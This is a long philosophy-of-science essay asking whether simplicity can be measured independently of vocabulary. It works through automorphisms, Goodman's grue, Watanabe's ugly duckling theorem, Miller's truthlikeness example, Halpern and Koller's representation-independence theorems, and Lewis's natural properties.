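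As Barrett points out, the subset criterion can't support this argument because the two state spaces have different elements. A rearrangement of positions and velocities isn't a rearrangement of positions and momenta, so neither set of automorphisms can contain the other. In *What scientific theories could not be*, Halvorson (2011) objects to inferring that two theories are different because their structures are different. Heisenberg formulated quantum mechanics with matrices and Schrödinger with waves. An algebra of matrices doesn't have the same structure as a space of wave functions, but physicists regard the two formulations as equivalent.

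Comparing whole theories through a translation between them can avoid the problem of different elements. This method uses *category theory* to treat each theory as a collection of models and the structure-preserving maps between them. In *Nomic Structure and Reduction* (2026), Gryb and Thébault summarise the idea as "the fewer isomorphisms the more structure", where an isomorphism is a reversible map of this kind. They stress that the comparison always depends on the chosen way of turning models of one theory into models of the other.

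Barrett shows that the comparison can depend on which translation between the theories we choose. Suppose one theory has the predicates *p* and *q*, another has *r* and *s*, and neither has any axioms. If we translate *p* as *r* and *q* as *s*, the theories have the same amount of structure. If we translate both *p* and *q* as *r*, nothing corresponds to *s*, so the second theory seems to have something extra. If we translate both *r* and *s* as *p*, the first theory seems to have something extra. In physics there is often an obvious translation, such as the Legendre transformation between Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which converts velocities into momenta. But Barrett grants that we still lack a general method for choosing a translation.

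### Theories as classes of models

Automorphisms belong to models and not to sentences, so one might hope that this approach avoids the problem of language altogether. The hope fits well with the *semantic view of theories*, which Patrick Suppes, Bas van Fraassen and others developed as an alternative to treating theories as sets of sentences. On this view, a theory is a class of models, and different sets of axioms can describe the same class. (This is a third use of "semantic". It concerns what a theory is, not how to measure its simplicity.)

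Halvorson argues that the view, taken literally, can treat different theories as the same and equivalent theories as different. Lutz (2012), in *What's Right With a Syntactic Approach to Theories and Models?*, discusses one of Halvorson's examples of the first error. A simpler version needs only two properties, P and Q. Theory A says that exactly one thing exists. Theory B adds that if this thing has P, it also has Q. Only theory A allows the thing to have P without Q, but both theories allow Q without P. If a model is just an object and some unlabelled properties, these two cases look alike, so every model of either theory matches a model of the other.

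To tell the theories apart, we have to keep track of which property is which. Clark Glymour replied to Halvorson that models in logic textbooks already do this, because they assign a set of objects to each symbol of a language. Halvorson answered that the semantic view then loses its supposed independence from language. Lutz argues that replacing the symbols with indices, such as numbers, still brings in a vocabulary "through the back door", because "property 1" and "property 2" serve the same purpose as P and Q. Listing the properties in a fixed order avoids committing to particular labels, but anyone can still use the positions in the list as names.

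Halvorson's second complaint is that the semantic view can treat one theory as two. For example, we can describe the integers using addition alone, or using addition, zero and negation. The models differ because the second kind also includes zero and negation. But addition is enough to define zero as the number that changes nothing when added, and −*x* as the number that gives zero when added to *x*. Mathematicians would therefore regard the two descriptions as formulations of the same theory.

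### Definitional equivalence

Logicians have a precise notion for such cases. Two theories are *definitionally equivalent* if we can add definitions of each theory's symbols to the other theory, and the two enlarged theories are then logically equivalent. For example, one theory of order may use "<" and another "≤". We add these definitions:

- To the first theory: *x* ≤ *y* if and only if *x* < *y* or *x* = *y*.
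- To the second theory: *x* < *y* if and only if *x* ≤ *y* and *x* ≠ *y*.

If both theories start with the usual axioms for their symbol, each enlarged theory now implies everything in the other.

The models still differ in how many pairs they relate. Among three points in order, "<" holds for three pairs and "≤" holds for six, because "≤" also relates each point to itself. A measure that counted related pairs would make the theory that uses "≤" twice as complex as the one that uses "<". Counting automorphisms works better here, since each model has only one.

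Halvorson points out that definability requires reference to a language, so defenders of a purely semantic view can't use it to repair their view. In *What Was the Syntax-Semantics Debate in the Philosophy of Science About?* (2015), Lutz argues that the supposed difference in language dependence is an illusion and that both sides can use definability. Both need a rule for when two descriptions express the same theory, whether those descriptions are sets of sentences or classes of models, and definitional equivalence can serve as the rule in either case.

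However, definitional equivalence compares only the form of theories, so it can count too many of them as the same. Lutz observes that a French physicist's "température" may be translated as "temperature", but "pression" may not. To enforce this, we need sentences that fix the meanings of the words. Without them, "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" are definitionally equivalent, because we can define "grue" as "green". A measure that gave the same value to all theories equivalent in this sense would fail the discrimination condition.

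### Green and grue models

Automorphisms distinguish H1 (all emeralds are green) from H2 (all emeralds are grue) only after we choose a vocabulary. Our example model has four elements, the stages of an emerald in 2030, 2040, 2060 and 2070. If the vocabulary is "green" and "blue", H1 makes all four stages green, so any of the 24 rearrangements is an automorphism. H2 makes the first two green and the last two blue, so only the four rearrangements that keep each stage within its pair are automorphisms. These four are a proper subset of the 24, so H1 ascribes less structure to the emerald.

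| Vocabulary | Automorphisms on H1 | Automorphisms on H2 | Hypothesis with less structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green, blue | 24 | 4 | H1 |
| Grue, bleen | 4 | 24 | H2 |
| Either pair, plus "before 2050" | 4 | 4 | Neither |

The criterion therefore fails the translation condition if each person applies it to models in their own vocabulary. Adding "before 2050" makes each vocabulary definable in terms of the other. This removes the disagreement, but it also removes the difference between the hypotheses.

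Removing the date, as physicists removed absolute rest, wouldn't break the tie, because which hypothesis needs the date depends on which predicates are basic. H2 needs it if "green" and "blue" are basic, and H1 needs it if "grue" and "bleen" are. The argument against absolute rest doesn't depend on such a choice, because Newtonian and Galilean spacetime share the same durations, distances and straight paths, and Newtonian spacetime only adds a standard of rest.

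## Whether a measure can ignore vocabulary and still rank theories

All the measures so far depend on a prior choice, such as a list of kinds, a family of curves, a question or a set of basic predicates. Critics of semantic simplicity think this is not a coincidence. A semantic notion is supposed to avoid tricks like writing all of physics as Ξ = 0 to make it look simple. But Scorzato writes that "nobody ever defined precisely a semantic notion that is able to escape this problem".

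The claim that nobody has yet found a good definition is historical, and one good definition would refute it. It doesn't establish the stronger claim that no such definition is possible, which needs a proof. Thomas Kuhn held that values such as simplicity are necessarily imprecise. Scorzato replies that an imprecise value differs from an arbitrary one only if it has a limited range of readings, and that nobody has defined this range. If the stronger claim is true, nobody will ever be able to define it.

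The historical claim is roughly right, but the reason is not a lack of precise definitions. *Technical notes on a theory of simplicity* formalises a measure by Samuel Richmond, who generalised Goodman's work. On this measure, a theory is simple if small parts of its models have only a few different structures. For example, points in a line are very simple because any three have the same structure, with one first, one in the middle and one last.

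Richmond's measure is precise and concerns models, not sentences, but its rankings still depend on vocabulary. For example, we can apply it to an emerald with two stages before 2050 and two after. If the emerald is always green, all pairs of stages are alike. If it is grue, there are three kinds of pair: both green, both blue, and one of each. The green hypothesis is simpler because it has fewer kinds of pair, but if we describe the stages as grue or bleen instead, the ranking reverses. Lewis's "Everything is F" also scores as well as any theory can, because all things have the same description in a language whose only predicate is F.

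The MDL penalty is a better counterexample to Scorzato's claim, because relabelling the members of a family of hypotheses never changes it. However, the penalty is 0 for any family with only one member, so it can't rank theories that have no adjustable parameters.

### Rearranging the worlds

A short argument supports the stronger claim. Suppose there are only three emeralds, each green or blue, and nothing else about them matters. This gives eight possible worlds: GGG, GGB, GBG, BGG, GBB, BGB, BBG and BBB. A proposition is any set of these worlds, so there are 2⁸ = 256 propositions. "All three are green" contains only GGG, and "green, green, blue" contains only GGB.

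Suppose people examine the first two emeralds before 2050 and the third one later. In Goodman's version, the first two are grue if they are green, and the third is grue if it is blue. Someone who uses "grue" and "bleen" instead of "green" and "blue" describes GGG as "grue, grue, bleen" and GGB as "grue, grue, grue". The change of vocabulary therefore swaps these two worlds, along with every other pair of worlds that differ only in the third emerald.

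We can find a vocabulary for any rearrangement of the worlds. For a given rearrangement, we call an emerald "vert" in a world if it is green in the world to which the rearrangement sends that world. The eight worlds can be rearranged in 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 40,320 ways. Most of these produce very awkward words, because whether one emerald is vert may depend on the colours of the other two. But as with grue, we can also define "green" in terms of the new words, so logic alone gives no reason to exclude them.

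Suppose a ranking stays the same under all these rearrangements, and two propositions A and B contain the same number of worlds. If we exchange the worlds that are only in A with those that are only in B, one for one, and leave the rest alone, A becomes B and B becomes A. A ranking that put A ahead of B before the exchange would have to put B ahead of A afterwards. Since the ranking doesn't change, it can't put either ahead.

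The ranking can therefore depend only on how many worlds a proposition contains. "All three emeralds are green" ties with "the first two are green and the third is blue", since each contains one world. "The first emerald is green" ties with "an even number of emeralds are green", since each contains four (counting zero as even). The measure can assign at most nine different values to the 256 propositions, one for each number of worlds from zero to eight.

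Such a measure can still distinguish "all three are green" from "the first is green", which is true in more worlds. Popper, Kemeny and Bennett made this comparison of content in different ways. The argument explains why a count of possibilities alone couldn't separate H1 (all emeralds are green) from H2 (all emeralds are grue), however cleverly the count was used. A measure that satisfies the translation condition for every possible vocabulary therefore fails the discrimination condition.

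The argument assumes that the rule for measuring simplicity treats all vocabularies alike. Its conclusion therefore does not apply to a rule that specifies a vocabulary, such as "count changes of colour".

### Ugly ducklings

Similar reasoning seems to show that everything resembles everything else equally. Satosi Watanabe called this result the theorem of the ugly duckling because it suggests that an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* sets out the premises and the proof.

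Gems that are either green or blue and either large or small come in four types. Each predicate either applies to a type or doesn't, so if we count predicates that apply to exactly the same types as one, there are 2⁴ = 16 predicates, including one that applies to every gem and one that applies to none.

Large green gems and small green gems share four predicates: "green", "green or large", "green or small", and the one that applies to every gem. Large green gems and small blue gems seem much less alike, but they also share four: "large if and only if green", "green or small", "blue or large", and the one that applies to every gem. Every pair of types shares four, because a predicate that applies to both may or may not apply to each of the other two types, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 possibilities. With *n* types there are 2ⁿ predicates, and any two types share 2ⁿ⁻² of them.

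Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, proved a general theorem that covers both the ugly duckling and Goodman's emeralds. With four types, rearranging the types doesn't change the full list of 16 predicates, and some rearrangement turns any pair of types into any other pair. So no count over the whole list can make one pair more alike than another.

The conclusion that all gems are equally alike requires two more premises. Every predicate must correspond to a property, and the degree of resemblance must depend only on how many properties two things share and how many they don't. Blumson rejects the second premise and gives more weight to properties that are more natural or important.

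Many philosophers would rather reject the first premise and recognise fewer properties. Blumson argues that this often fails, and that David Armstrong's theory of properties, for example, implies that each thing has at most one property. No two different things then share a property, so all things are again equally alike.

A suitable short list does produce differences in resemblance, but they depend on what is on the list. In the last row of the table, a gem is "matched" if it is large and green or small and blue, and "mismatched" otherwise.

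| Predicates that count | Shared by large green and small green | Shared by large green and large blue | Shared by large green and small blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Green, blue, large, small | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Green, blue, matched, mismatched | 1 | 0 | 1 |

*Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (Imafuku, 2025) weights each predicate by the length of the computer programs that generate it. A quantity like temperature determines how much length matters. At infinite temperature, all programs count equally and everything is equally alike, as in Watanabe's theorem. At lower temperatures, shorter programs count for more, and some things are again more alike than others. But the length of a program depends on the machine, so this method also requires choosing a language.

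### Closeness to the truth

Philosophers of science faced the same difficulty when they tried to say what makes one false theory closer to the truth than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) describes an example by David Miller. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. A natural way to judge a false description is to count its errors. "Cold, rainy and windy" contains one error, and "cold, dry and still" contains three.

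Miller introduced two new words. The weather is *Minnesotan* if it is hot and rainy or cold and dry, and *Arizonan* if it is hot and windy or cold and still. The true weather is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. We can now translate the false descriptions and count their errors again:

| In ordinary words | Errors | In Miller's words | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | Cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
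| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | Cold, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | Cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

The closest description is now the furthest, and vice versa. As with grue, we can define either vocabulary in terms of the other. The weather is rainy if it is either hot and Minnesotan or cold and not Minnesotan, and we can define "windy" from "Arizonan" in the same way. Switching to Miller's vocabulary leaves the hot worlds in place and swaps the cold ones in pairs, so it is one of the 40,320 possible rearrangements of the eight worlds.

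According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theorist of truthlikeness who has only a set of worlds with no further structure can use only how many worlds a proposition contains, whether it is true, and what it implies. Someone who hopes to use simplicity to find the truth doesn't yet know whether a proposition is true, and the other two properties don't distinguish green from grue.

One reply to Miller is that "hot", "rainy" and "windy" describe real divisions in nature and Miller's words don't. If so, it is hard to estimate closeness to the truth unless we know which words describe real divisions. If we learn only that it is rainy, then in ordinary words "cold, rainy and windy" must be closer to the truth than "cold, dry and windy", because the two differ only about rain. In Miller's words this doesn't follow, and it is false if the weather is hot, rainy and windy.

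Pavel Tichý replied more boldly that the translations are incorrect. In his view, a possibility is partly defined by which other possibilities are next to it. "Hot, rainy, windy" is one step away from "cold, rainy, windy", but their supposed translations are three steps apart, so at least one of the translations expresses a different proposition from the original.

In the emerald case, this would mean that H1 and its translation into grulers are different propositions, so they could differ in simplicity. A serious drawback is that physicists who treat mass and position as basic in classical mechanics might no longer be discussing the same theory as those who treat mass and momentum as basic. Tichý's reply also leaves open which arrangement of possibilities to prefer.

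### Inference that ignores representation

In *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, Halpern and Koller proved similar results about reasoning with probabilities. Their examples use the principle of *maximum entropy*, which is to choose the most evenly spread probabilities that our information allows.

Suppose we know nothing about an object and ask whether it is colourful. If "colourful" is the only word in the language, there are two possibilities, and maximum entropy gives "colourful" a probability of 1/2. If the language instead has "red", "blue" and "green", each of which may be true or false of the object, there are eight possibilities. The object is colourful in all but one of them, so the probability rises to 7/8.

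In another example, we know only that half of all birds fly, and we want the probability that something is a bird. With the words "bird" and "flies", there are four combinations. Giving each a probability of 1/4 fits the information, so the probability of a bird is 1/2. With the words "bird" and "flying bird", there are only three possibilities, because every flying bird is a bird. Each gets a probability of 1/3, and the thing is a bird in two of them, so the probability of a bird is 2/3.

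Halpern and Koller asked whether any method of inference avoids this. They define a change of representation as a translation that preserves "or" and "not". A translation is *faithful* if it adds no logical information, so that one claim implies another after the translation exactly when it did before. For example, we can faithfully translate "colourful" as "red, blue or green". A method of inference is *representation independent* if it always reaches the same conclusions, in translated form, when we translate our information.

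They prove that when such a method is given non-probabilistic information, meaning information that some claims are certain, it can conclude little more than logic already does. If the information implies a claim, the claim's probability is 1, and if the information excludes the claim, its probability is 0. Otherwise, the most the method can conclude is that the probability is between 0 and 1.

The colours illustrate the idea of the proof. Suppose a method gives "colourful" a probability α between 0 and 1 when we have no information. We can faithfully translate "colourful" as "red", so "red" must also have probability α, and so must "blue" and "green". But we can also translate it as "red, blue or green", which must therefore have probability α too. If an object can have only one of these colours, the probability of "red, blue or green" is 3α, which can't equal α.

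The theorem is weaker for information that is itself probabilistic. Halpern and Koller describe a representation-independent method that goes beyond logical deduction in one case. Given that a claim has a probability of at least 1/4, the method yields a probability of at least 1/3. The method has no practical appeal, but it is a counterexample to the idea that representation-independent methods can only make logical deductions.

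A further theorem rules out something people do want. We normally treat unrelated matters as independent until we learn otherwise. Halpern and Koller show that no representation-independent method can do this, even in a very weak form. We can see why from a case with rain and a coin:

1. We know only that the probability of rain is 1/2, and we know nothing about the coin. By default, rain and heads are independent, so heads has the same probability *x* whether or not it rains.
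2. Let "reads" mean heads if it is dry and tails if it rains. Exchanging "heads" for "reads" is a faithful change of representation that leaves our information about rain alone, so rain and reads must be independent too.
3. The probability of reads is *x* if it is dry and 1 − *x* if it rains. These are equal only if *x* is 1/2, so heads must have a probability of 1/2.
4. We can also translate "heads" as the first of three possible outcomes of a spinner, and "tails" as the other two. The first outcome must then have a probability of 1/2. The same argument applies to the second and third outcomes, so the probabilities add up to 3/2, which is impossible.

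Halpern and Koller tried many other definitions of representation independence in case theirs was too strict, but the same kind of argument applied to all of them. The translations the argument needs, such as "colourful" as "red", are too ordinary to exclude.

### From probability to simplicity

These theorems concern methods of inference, so they don't directly limit measures of simplicity. The argument about colours relies on adding probabilities, but we don't add the simplicity of "red" to the simplicity of "blue". To apply the theorems to measures of simplicity, we need an extra premise that connects simplicity to probability.

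Jeffreys hoped that one rule, 2^−k, would determine prior probabilities from simplicity in every representation. Under such a rule, a representation-independent measure of simplicity would give representation-independent priors. But before any evidence comes in, a representation-independent method can't give a definite probability to any claim that might be either true or false. So if such a rule holds, no representation-independent measure of simplicity exists. This is consistent with Sober's point about probabilities, which applies only once someone has specified the probabilities.

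Popper would have rejected this premise, because he didn't think simpler theories were more probable. We can avoid relying on probabilities by requiring that simplicity itself stay the same under every faithful change of representation. This requirement is stricter than the one about rearranging worlds, because a change of representation can also split worlds into finer ones.

With the three emeralds, "all three are green" is true in one world and false in seven, while "the first is green" is true in four and false in four. Suppose that one new vocabulary distinguishes four versions of GGG, and another distinguishes four versions of BBB. In the first vocabulary, "all three are green" is true in four worlds and false in seven. In the second, "the first is green" is also true in four worlds and false in seven, because the four versions of BBB join the three other worlds where it is false. A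 rearrangement of the worlds can now turn one proposition into the other, so they must be equally simple.

The same method works for any two propositions that are true in some worlds and false in others, so all such propositions rank equally. A measure that ignores this much cannot rank them even by content, and can only distinguish them from tautologies and contradictions.

So the stronger claim is true if escaping the problem means ranking theories the same way under every possible recoding. The critics still have to show that a semantic measure must meet such a demanding standard.

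### Which recodings matter

The best reply is that a measure's rankings need not stay the same under every recoding. Physicists expect their conclusions to hold when they switch from feet to metres, but they have no reason to expect this when they switch to a word like "vert", which can make the description of one emerald depend on the colours of two others. Halpern and Koller say much the same about inference. We may want our conclusions to hold after translating "colourful" as "red, blue or green", but not after translating "red" as "sparrow".

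Halpern and Koller don't think the choice of language should decide everything. Two agents with different sensors, and therefore different vocabularies, can both talk about the distance to a tree. Before they have observed anything, it would be odd if they had different opinions about this distance, and odder still if they had to change their opinions after exchanging sensors. They conclude that inferences should stay the same under changes between reasonable representations, but not under all changes.

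We can construct a method that is invariant under whichever changes of representation we consider reasonable. The method starts with a set of probability distributions and updates them as information arrives. It is invariant under a given change of representation exactly when the starting distributions in the two representations correspond to each other, so we choose starting distributions that meet this condition for the changes we have in mind.

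One method is to divide a description into components, such as an object's colour and species, and start with all the distributions that make the components independent. This keeps the default assumption of independence, and it is invariant when we reorder the components or make finer distinctions within one of them, such as by dividing "colourful" into three colours. It isn't invariant under changes that mix colour with species.

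This proves that a method can be invariant under a large and natural class of recodings and still draw useful conclusions. It doesn't yet help with grue. If each of the three emeralds is a component, swapping green and blue for the third emerald alone recodes only one component, so the method must treat GGG and GGB alike. The method also treats the emeralds as independent, so the first two can't be used to predict the third.

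To separate GGG from GGB, we need a smaller class of recodings. The table compares three possibilities:

| Recodings that must not change the ranking | Number | Can "all green" and "green, green, blue" differ? | Can "the first is green" and "an even number are green" differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any rearrangement of the eight worlds | 40,320 | No | No |
| Reordering the emeralds, and exchanging green and blue for any of them separately | 48 | No | Yes |
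| Reordering the emeralds, and exchanging green and blue for all of them together | 12 | Yes | Yes |

With the last class, we can even define a measure that ranks "all green" (GGG) as simpler than "green, green, blue" (GGB). The measure counts a world as simpler when more of the 12 recodings in the class leave it unchanged. Six leave GGG unchanged, because we can reorder three green emeralds in any way. Only two leave GGB unchanged, because we can only do nothing or exchange the first two emeralds. The measure depends only on the proposition and the class of recodings, so we don't need to count words.

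However, someone who thinks in grulers can also propose a class of 12 recodings, which reorder the emeralds' grulers and exchange grue and bleen for all the emeralds together. In that class, 6 recodings leave GGB unchanged and only 2 leave GGG unchanged, so "all grue" is simpler. The two classes share only 4 recodings, but they have the same size and structure, so we can't tell from the recodings alone which class is right.

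In the first class, reordering two emeralds means exchanging their colours, and in the second it means exchanging their grulers. To choose between the classes, we must decide whether a green emerald examined before 2050 is the same in the relevant respect as a green one examined later. Philosophers have appealed to natural properties, the past use of words and background knowledge to settle such questions. Scorzato instead admits only reformulations that preserve a theory's empirical content, including what scientists can measure.

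## Choosing the vocabulary: natural properties, past use and background facts

Philosophers have proposed three kinds of reason for treating colours, and not grulers, as basic. David Lewis thought that some properties are objectively more natural than others. Nelson Goodman appealed to how our words have been used in the past. Elliott Sober and John Norton appeal to what scientists already know about the subject they are studying.

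### Natural properties

On Lewis's account, a few properties and relations are *perfectly natural*, meaning that they are fundamental and their distribution settles everything else about the world. Mass, charge and spin are candidates from physics. When systems of truths compete to supply the laws of nature, every predicate in them must stand for a perfectly natural property or relation, which disqualifies "Everything is F". Sider (2024), in *Accept no substitutes*, explains that the required language is a language in the logician's sense, a set of symbols paired with the things they stand for. Nobody has to speak it, so there could have been laws of nature without any speakers.

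Lewis did not define "natural" because the obvious definitions are circular, a reason Loewer (2007) quotes in *Laws and Natural Properties*. We can't define natural properties as the ones in laws of nature if we need them to tell laws from accidents, or as the ones that make things alike if being alike means sharing natural properties. Lewis accepted the distinction anyway, because so much else seemed to depend on it.

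Neither green nor grue is perfectly natural, but we can describe both in more basic terms, such as the wavelengths of light that a surface reflects. If wavelength is natural, only the description of grue needs a date, so "All emeralds are green" is simpler. People who grew up with "grue" will get the same result, because everyone must translate into the same language before measuring. If we use the shortest sentence in that language for each proposition, the measure satisfies the equivalence, translation and discrimination conditions. It still counts symbols, but the count now reflects how a proposition is built from fundamental properties, so we can fairly call the measure semantic.

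But choosing the right predicates isn't enough to define simplicity. *A Formal Analysis of the Best System Account of Lawhood* takes Lewis to be counting axioms, and quotes his admission that the simplicity of a formulation remains "an unsolved and difficult problem". We can turn two axioms into one by writing "and" between them. We can also rig the measure itself. Sider imagines one that gives every system the same score as an ordinary measure does, except for the complete list of field values at every point in spacetime, which gets a perfect score. He thinks Lewis should use naturalness to exclude this measure too.

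Logical words can also be rigged. Let S be any theory, and let "alls" mean "S is true, and all". Then "alls things are identical to themselves" expresses S without any unnatural predicates. In an earlier book, *Writing the Book of the World* (2011), Sider extends naturalness beyond predicates to words such as "all", "there is" and "and", and calls the extended notion *structure*. The basic vocabulary can then include "all" but exclude "alls".

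### Whether scientists could find the natural vocabulary

In 1989 Bas van Fraassen objected that scientists might do everything right and still miss Lewis's laws. Loewer develops the objection by imagining a "final theory", FT, which is true and meets the standards of physics better than any alternative that anyone could ever propose. FT is best in the language of the physicists who found it, but that may not be the natural language. For example, suppose a rival theory, LT, is equally strong, and the lengths are as follows:

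| | Physicists' language | Natural language |
|---|---|---|
| FT | 10 lines | 30 lines |
| LT | 40 lines | 20 lines |

On Lewis's account, LT supplies the laws, even though the shortest formulation of FT is half as long as the shortest formulation of LT. Physicists could know every particular fact about the world, in every language, and still not know the laws, because they wouldn't know which predicates are natural. Loewer also asks why the aims of physics should depend on a distinction that Lewis introduced for metaphysics.

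Sider replies that a realist about science should expect that physicists can follow the best methods and still be wrong about laws, as about anything else. Sider also denies that naturalness is foreign to physics, since physicists already try to find out which properties are fundamental.

Sider also doubts that the two vocabularies could differ much. Jonathan Cohen and Craig Callender had argued that Murray Gell-Mann's Eightfold Way, a classification of particles that relies on fractional charge, could be the best possible account of the facts and still fail to be a law if fractional charge isn't natural. But if fractional charge has a short definition in natural terms, we can substitute the definition and get a theory that is almost as simple. Similarly, if acceleration isn't fundamental, we can replace it in Newton's F = ma with the second derivative of position. If the definition of fractional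 charge is enormously long, it becomes unclear how Gell-Mann's term could have referred to that property.

This is a good defence of an account of what laws are, but it is less useful to scientists who want to use simplicity to choose a theory. They would first need to know which predicates are natural, and the best way to find out is to look at the predicates of successful theories, which scientists have chosen partly for their simplicity.

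Loewer responds by choosing the theory and its vocabulary together, as a "package deal". We consider every pair of a language and a true theory in that language, and pick the pair that best meets the standards of physics. The properties that the chosen theory uses then count as fundamental.

Sider objects that if the words may mean anything, a version of the trick with F still works. Suppose that all emeralds are green. We keep the usual meanings of "emerald" and "green" for the actual world, but in every other possible world we let "emerald" apply to everything and "green" to nothing. "All emeralds are green" is as short as before, but it is now true only in the actual world (leaving aside empty worlds). Sider shows that we can do the same with practically any theory that scientists would take seriously, so banning sentences that look too simple doesn't help.

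Loewer replies to such tricks that a theory's information has to be extractable. "Everything is F" isn't a credible theory because we can't tell what follows from it about anything scientists care about. He therefore proposes to judge theories by what they explain in the present language of science, or in any language that scientists rationally develop from it. He admits that this is vague. The proposal probably excludes Sider's reinterpreted emeralds, but only because it starts from the words we already have. It doesn't guarantee that scientists who started with grulers would end up with the same package.

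In later work, Loewer puts more weight on what a theory implies about the motions of material bodies such as planets. Fundamental laws don't mention planets, so each theory needs extra principles connecting planets with particles. Sider argues that if any such principles are allowed, the laws will depend only on the large-scale facts and on how many things there are, and not otherwise on what the particles do.

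### Laws relative to a set of kinds

Cohen and Callender give up the search for a single vocabulary. On their view, as Backmann and Reutlinger describe it in *Better Best Systems*, a generalisation is a law of a particular science if it belongs to the best system relative to that science's own predicates. Biologists and economists then don't have to wait for physicists to discover the natural properties. Callender and Cohen (2010), in *Special Sciences, Conspiracy and the Better Best System Account of Lawhood*, present this as a way for sciences like these to have laws without a conspiracy among fundamental particles.

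We can treat simplicity in the same way. H1 (all emeralds are green) is simpler relative to green and blue, and H2 (all emeralds are grue) is simpler relative to grue and bleen. Everyone can agree on both claims, whatever language they speak, so the relative measure is semantic. But an emerald dug up in 2060 will be either green or blue, and the measure gives us no reason to expect one rather than the other.

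There is also a set of kinds that contains only F, relative to which every truth is a law. According to *The Best System Account of Laws needs Natural Properties*, Cohen and Callender accept that trivial systems sometimes win, but reply that they don't win relative to the kinds we care about. Sider thinks that relativizing laws to kinds makes far too much else relative. Causation seems to depend on laws, so whether hunger caused someone to eat would also depend on a choice of kinds. Appealing to the kinds that scientists actually use doesn't help, because using a word depends partly on causation, so which kinds they use would be relative too.

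Sider's preferred way to avoid naturalness is just to list the properties that laws should be about, perhaps mass, charge, spin and separation in spacetime. The list fixes the vocabulary but doesn't explain why those properties are on it.

A list can also go out of date. Scorzato objects to relying on natural kinds because one of the main tasks of science is to discover new kinds, which may look weird at first. Quarks and Einstein's revised concept of time are examples. Relativity would have looked needlessly complicated if it had to be stated in the concepts of space and time accepted in 1900. Lewis could answer that the natural properties were the same all along and that physicists were mistaken about them. This is consistent, but it doesn't help us decide whether a strange new word is more like "quark" or more like "grue" when it first appears. In practice, scientists have to judge that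 by how well theories that use the word turn out.

### The history of a word

Goodman's answer to the problem of grue relies on how people have used words, not on hidden facts about nature. People have often *projected* the word "green", which means they have found that the examined things of some kind were green and inferred that the unexamined ones were too. Almost nobody has projected "grue". Goodman called predicates with a long record of projection *entrenched*, and held that when two conflicting hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, we should prefer the one with the better entrenched predicates. Words that apply to the same things share a record, so a German speaker who projects "grün" adds to the record of "green".

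Goodman meant this as a rule for induction, not as a measure of simplicity, but we could also use it to choose the primitive predicates in his calculus. The resulting measure would be semantic in one respect, because replacing a word with another for the same things wouldn't change it. Historians could in principle settle disputes about the vocabulary by checking which predicates people have projected.

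Harman explains that Goodman accepted that the earliest projections were blind. No predicate was entrenched when people first made inferences, so those inferences weren't yet justified. Harman himself worries that the account may be trivial. If we test a theory of projection by whether it fits our past projections, we may learn from entrenchment only that we have projected the sort of predicates we have projected.

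This problem would be worse if a community had always projected "grue". Its members would have predicted grue emeralds for centuries, and every prediction would have come true, just like ours. Their history would differ from ours only in the words they used, but by Goodman's rule they should expect blue emeralds after 2050 and we should expect green ones.

We might replace the record of use with a record of success. Suppose that experts judge how simple a type of model is by how well models of that type have worked, in their own field or in others. A type of model is a set of functions, such as all straight lines, so we can look for a measure on the space of functions that matches these judgements. In suitable cases, it would reproduce the usual count of parameters. It would also allow for exceptions, such as treating sine curves as simple in the study of sound, where they have long been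 successful. If the judgements do follow past success, a high rating for simplicity is a kind of evidence, much like a weather forecaster's good record.

Such a measure applies to sets of functions, not formulas, so rewriting an equation doesn't affect it. But it can't separate green from grue by their own records, which are equally good. The natural reply is that predicates similar to grue have already failed. For example, "green until 1990 and blue after that" was wrong about every emerald examined from 1990 onwards. We could conclude that predicates with a built-in change of colour are unreliable.

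However, someone who thinks in grulers can use the same argument against "green". In their vocabulary, the failed predicate is "grue until 1990, bleen until 2050 and grue after that". They could conclude that predicates with a built-in change of gruler are unreliable, including "green", which means "grue until 2050 and bleen after that". So a record of success supports a prediction only after we have decided which past cases count as similar.

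### How much work a hypothesis takes to use

One of Harman's examples shows why he counts the steps from a hypothesis to the data instead of the symbols. It has four readings, in which *y* is 2, 6, 8 and 18 when *x* is 1, 3, 4 and 9. Two hypotheses fit them perfectly:

- *y* = 2*x*
- *y* = 2*x* + (*x* − 1)(*x* − 3)(*x* − 4)(*x* − 9)

Harman introduces a symbol, $, that lets us write the second hypothesis as *y* = 2$*x*. This makes it about as short as the first, but no easier to use. If *x* is 7, the first hypothesis gives 14 at once. For the second, we have to replace the symbol with its definition and calculate 14 + 6 × 4 × 3 × (−2), which is −130.

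This explains why many abbreviations don't make a theory simpler, without requiring a list of natural properties. It also counts against theories that Harman calls *parasitic*, where you explain the data by working out what another theory implies and then modifying the result. An example is the hypothesis that you are a brain in a vat, receiving exactly the experiences you would have in an ordinary world. To predict what you will see next, you first have to work out what you would see in an ordinary world.

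Harman's measure isn't strictly semantic, because equivalent sentences can take different amounts of work. It is obvious that "A and B" implies A, but it takes some thought to see that "it is not the case that either A or B is false" does too. We could fix this by using whichever formulation is easiest for a given person, but the result would still depend on the person. Harman accepts that practice can make a hypothesis simpler. Someone who has learned the multiplication tables sees at once that 4 × 7 is 28, while someone who hasn't has to add up four sevens. With enough practice, a person might see the values of 2$*x* as quickly. When two people disagree about which hypothesis is simpler, both can be right, because they have different skills and interests.

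### Whether simplicity is a fact about us

If we choose a vocabulary for its past use or ease of use, simplicity seems to become a fact about us. Bialek (2017), in *Interest relativism in the best system analysis of laws*, distinguishes the objection that simplicity depends on minds from the objection that it is relative. We can answer the first by fixing a standard. If "simple" means "simple in terms of the predicates that people have in fact entrenched by 2026", we can use it to rank theories even for a world without people, and the ranking won't depend on anyone's thoughts in that world.

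Fixing a standard doesn't answer the second objection. Sider compares "simple" to "cool", which subcultures in Brooklyn apply to different songs. Each subculture may mean a definite property of the sound, which a song has whether or not anyone is listening. But in an important sense coolness still isn't objective, because each group has picked the property that suits its own taste. Likewise, the fixed standard for "simple" is only one of many, and another community could fix a different one.

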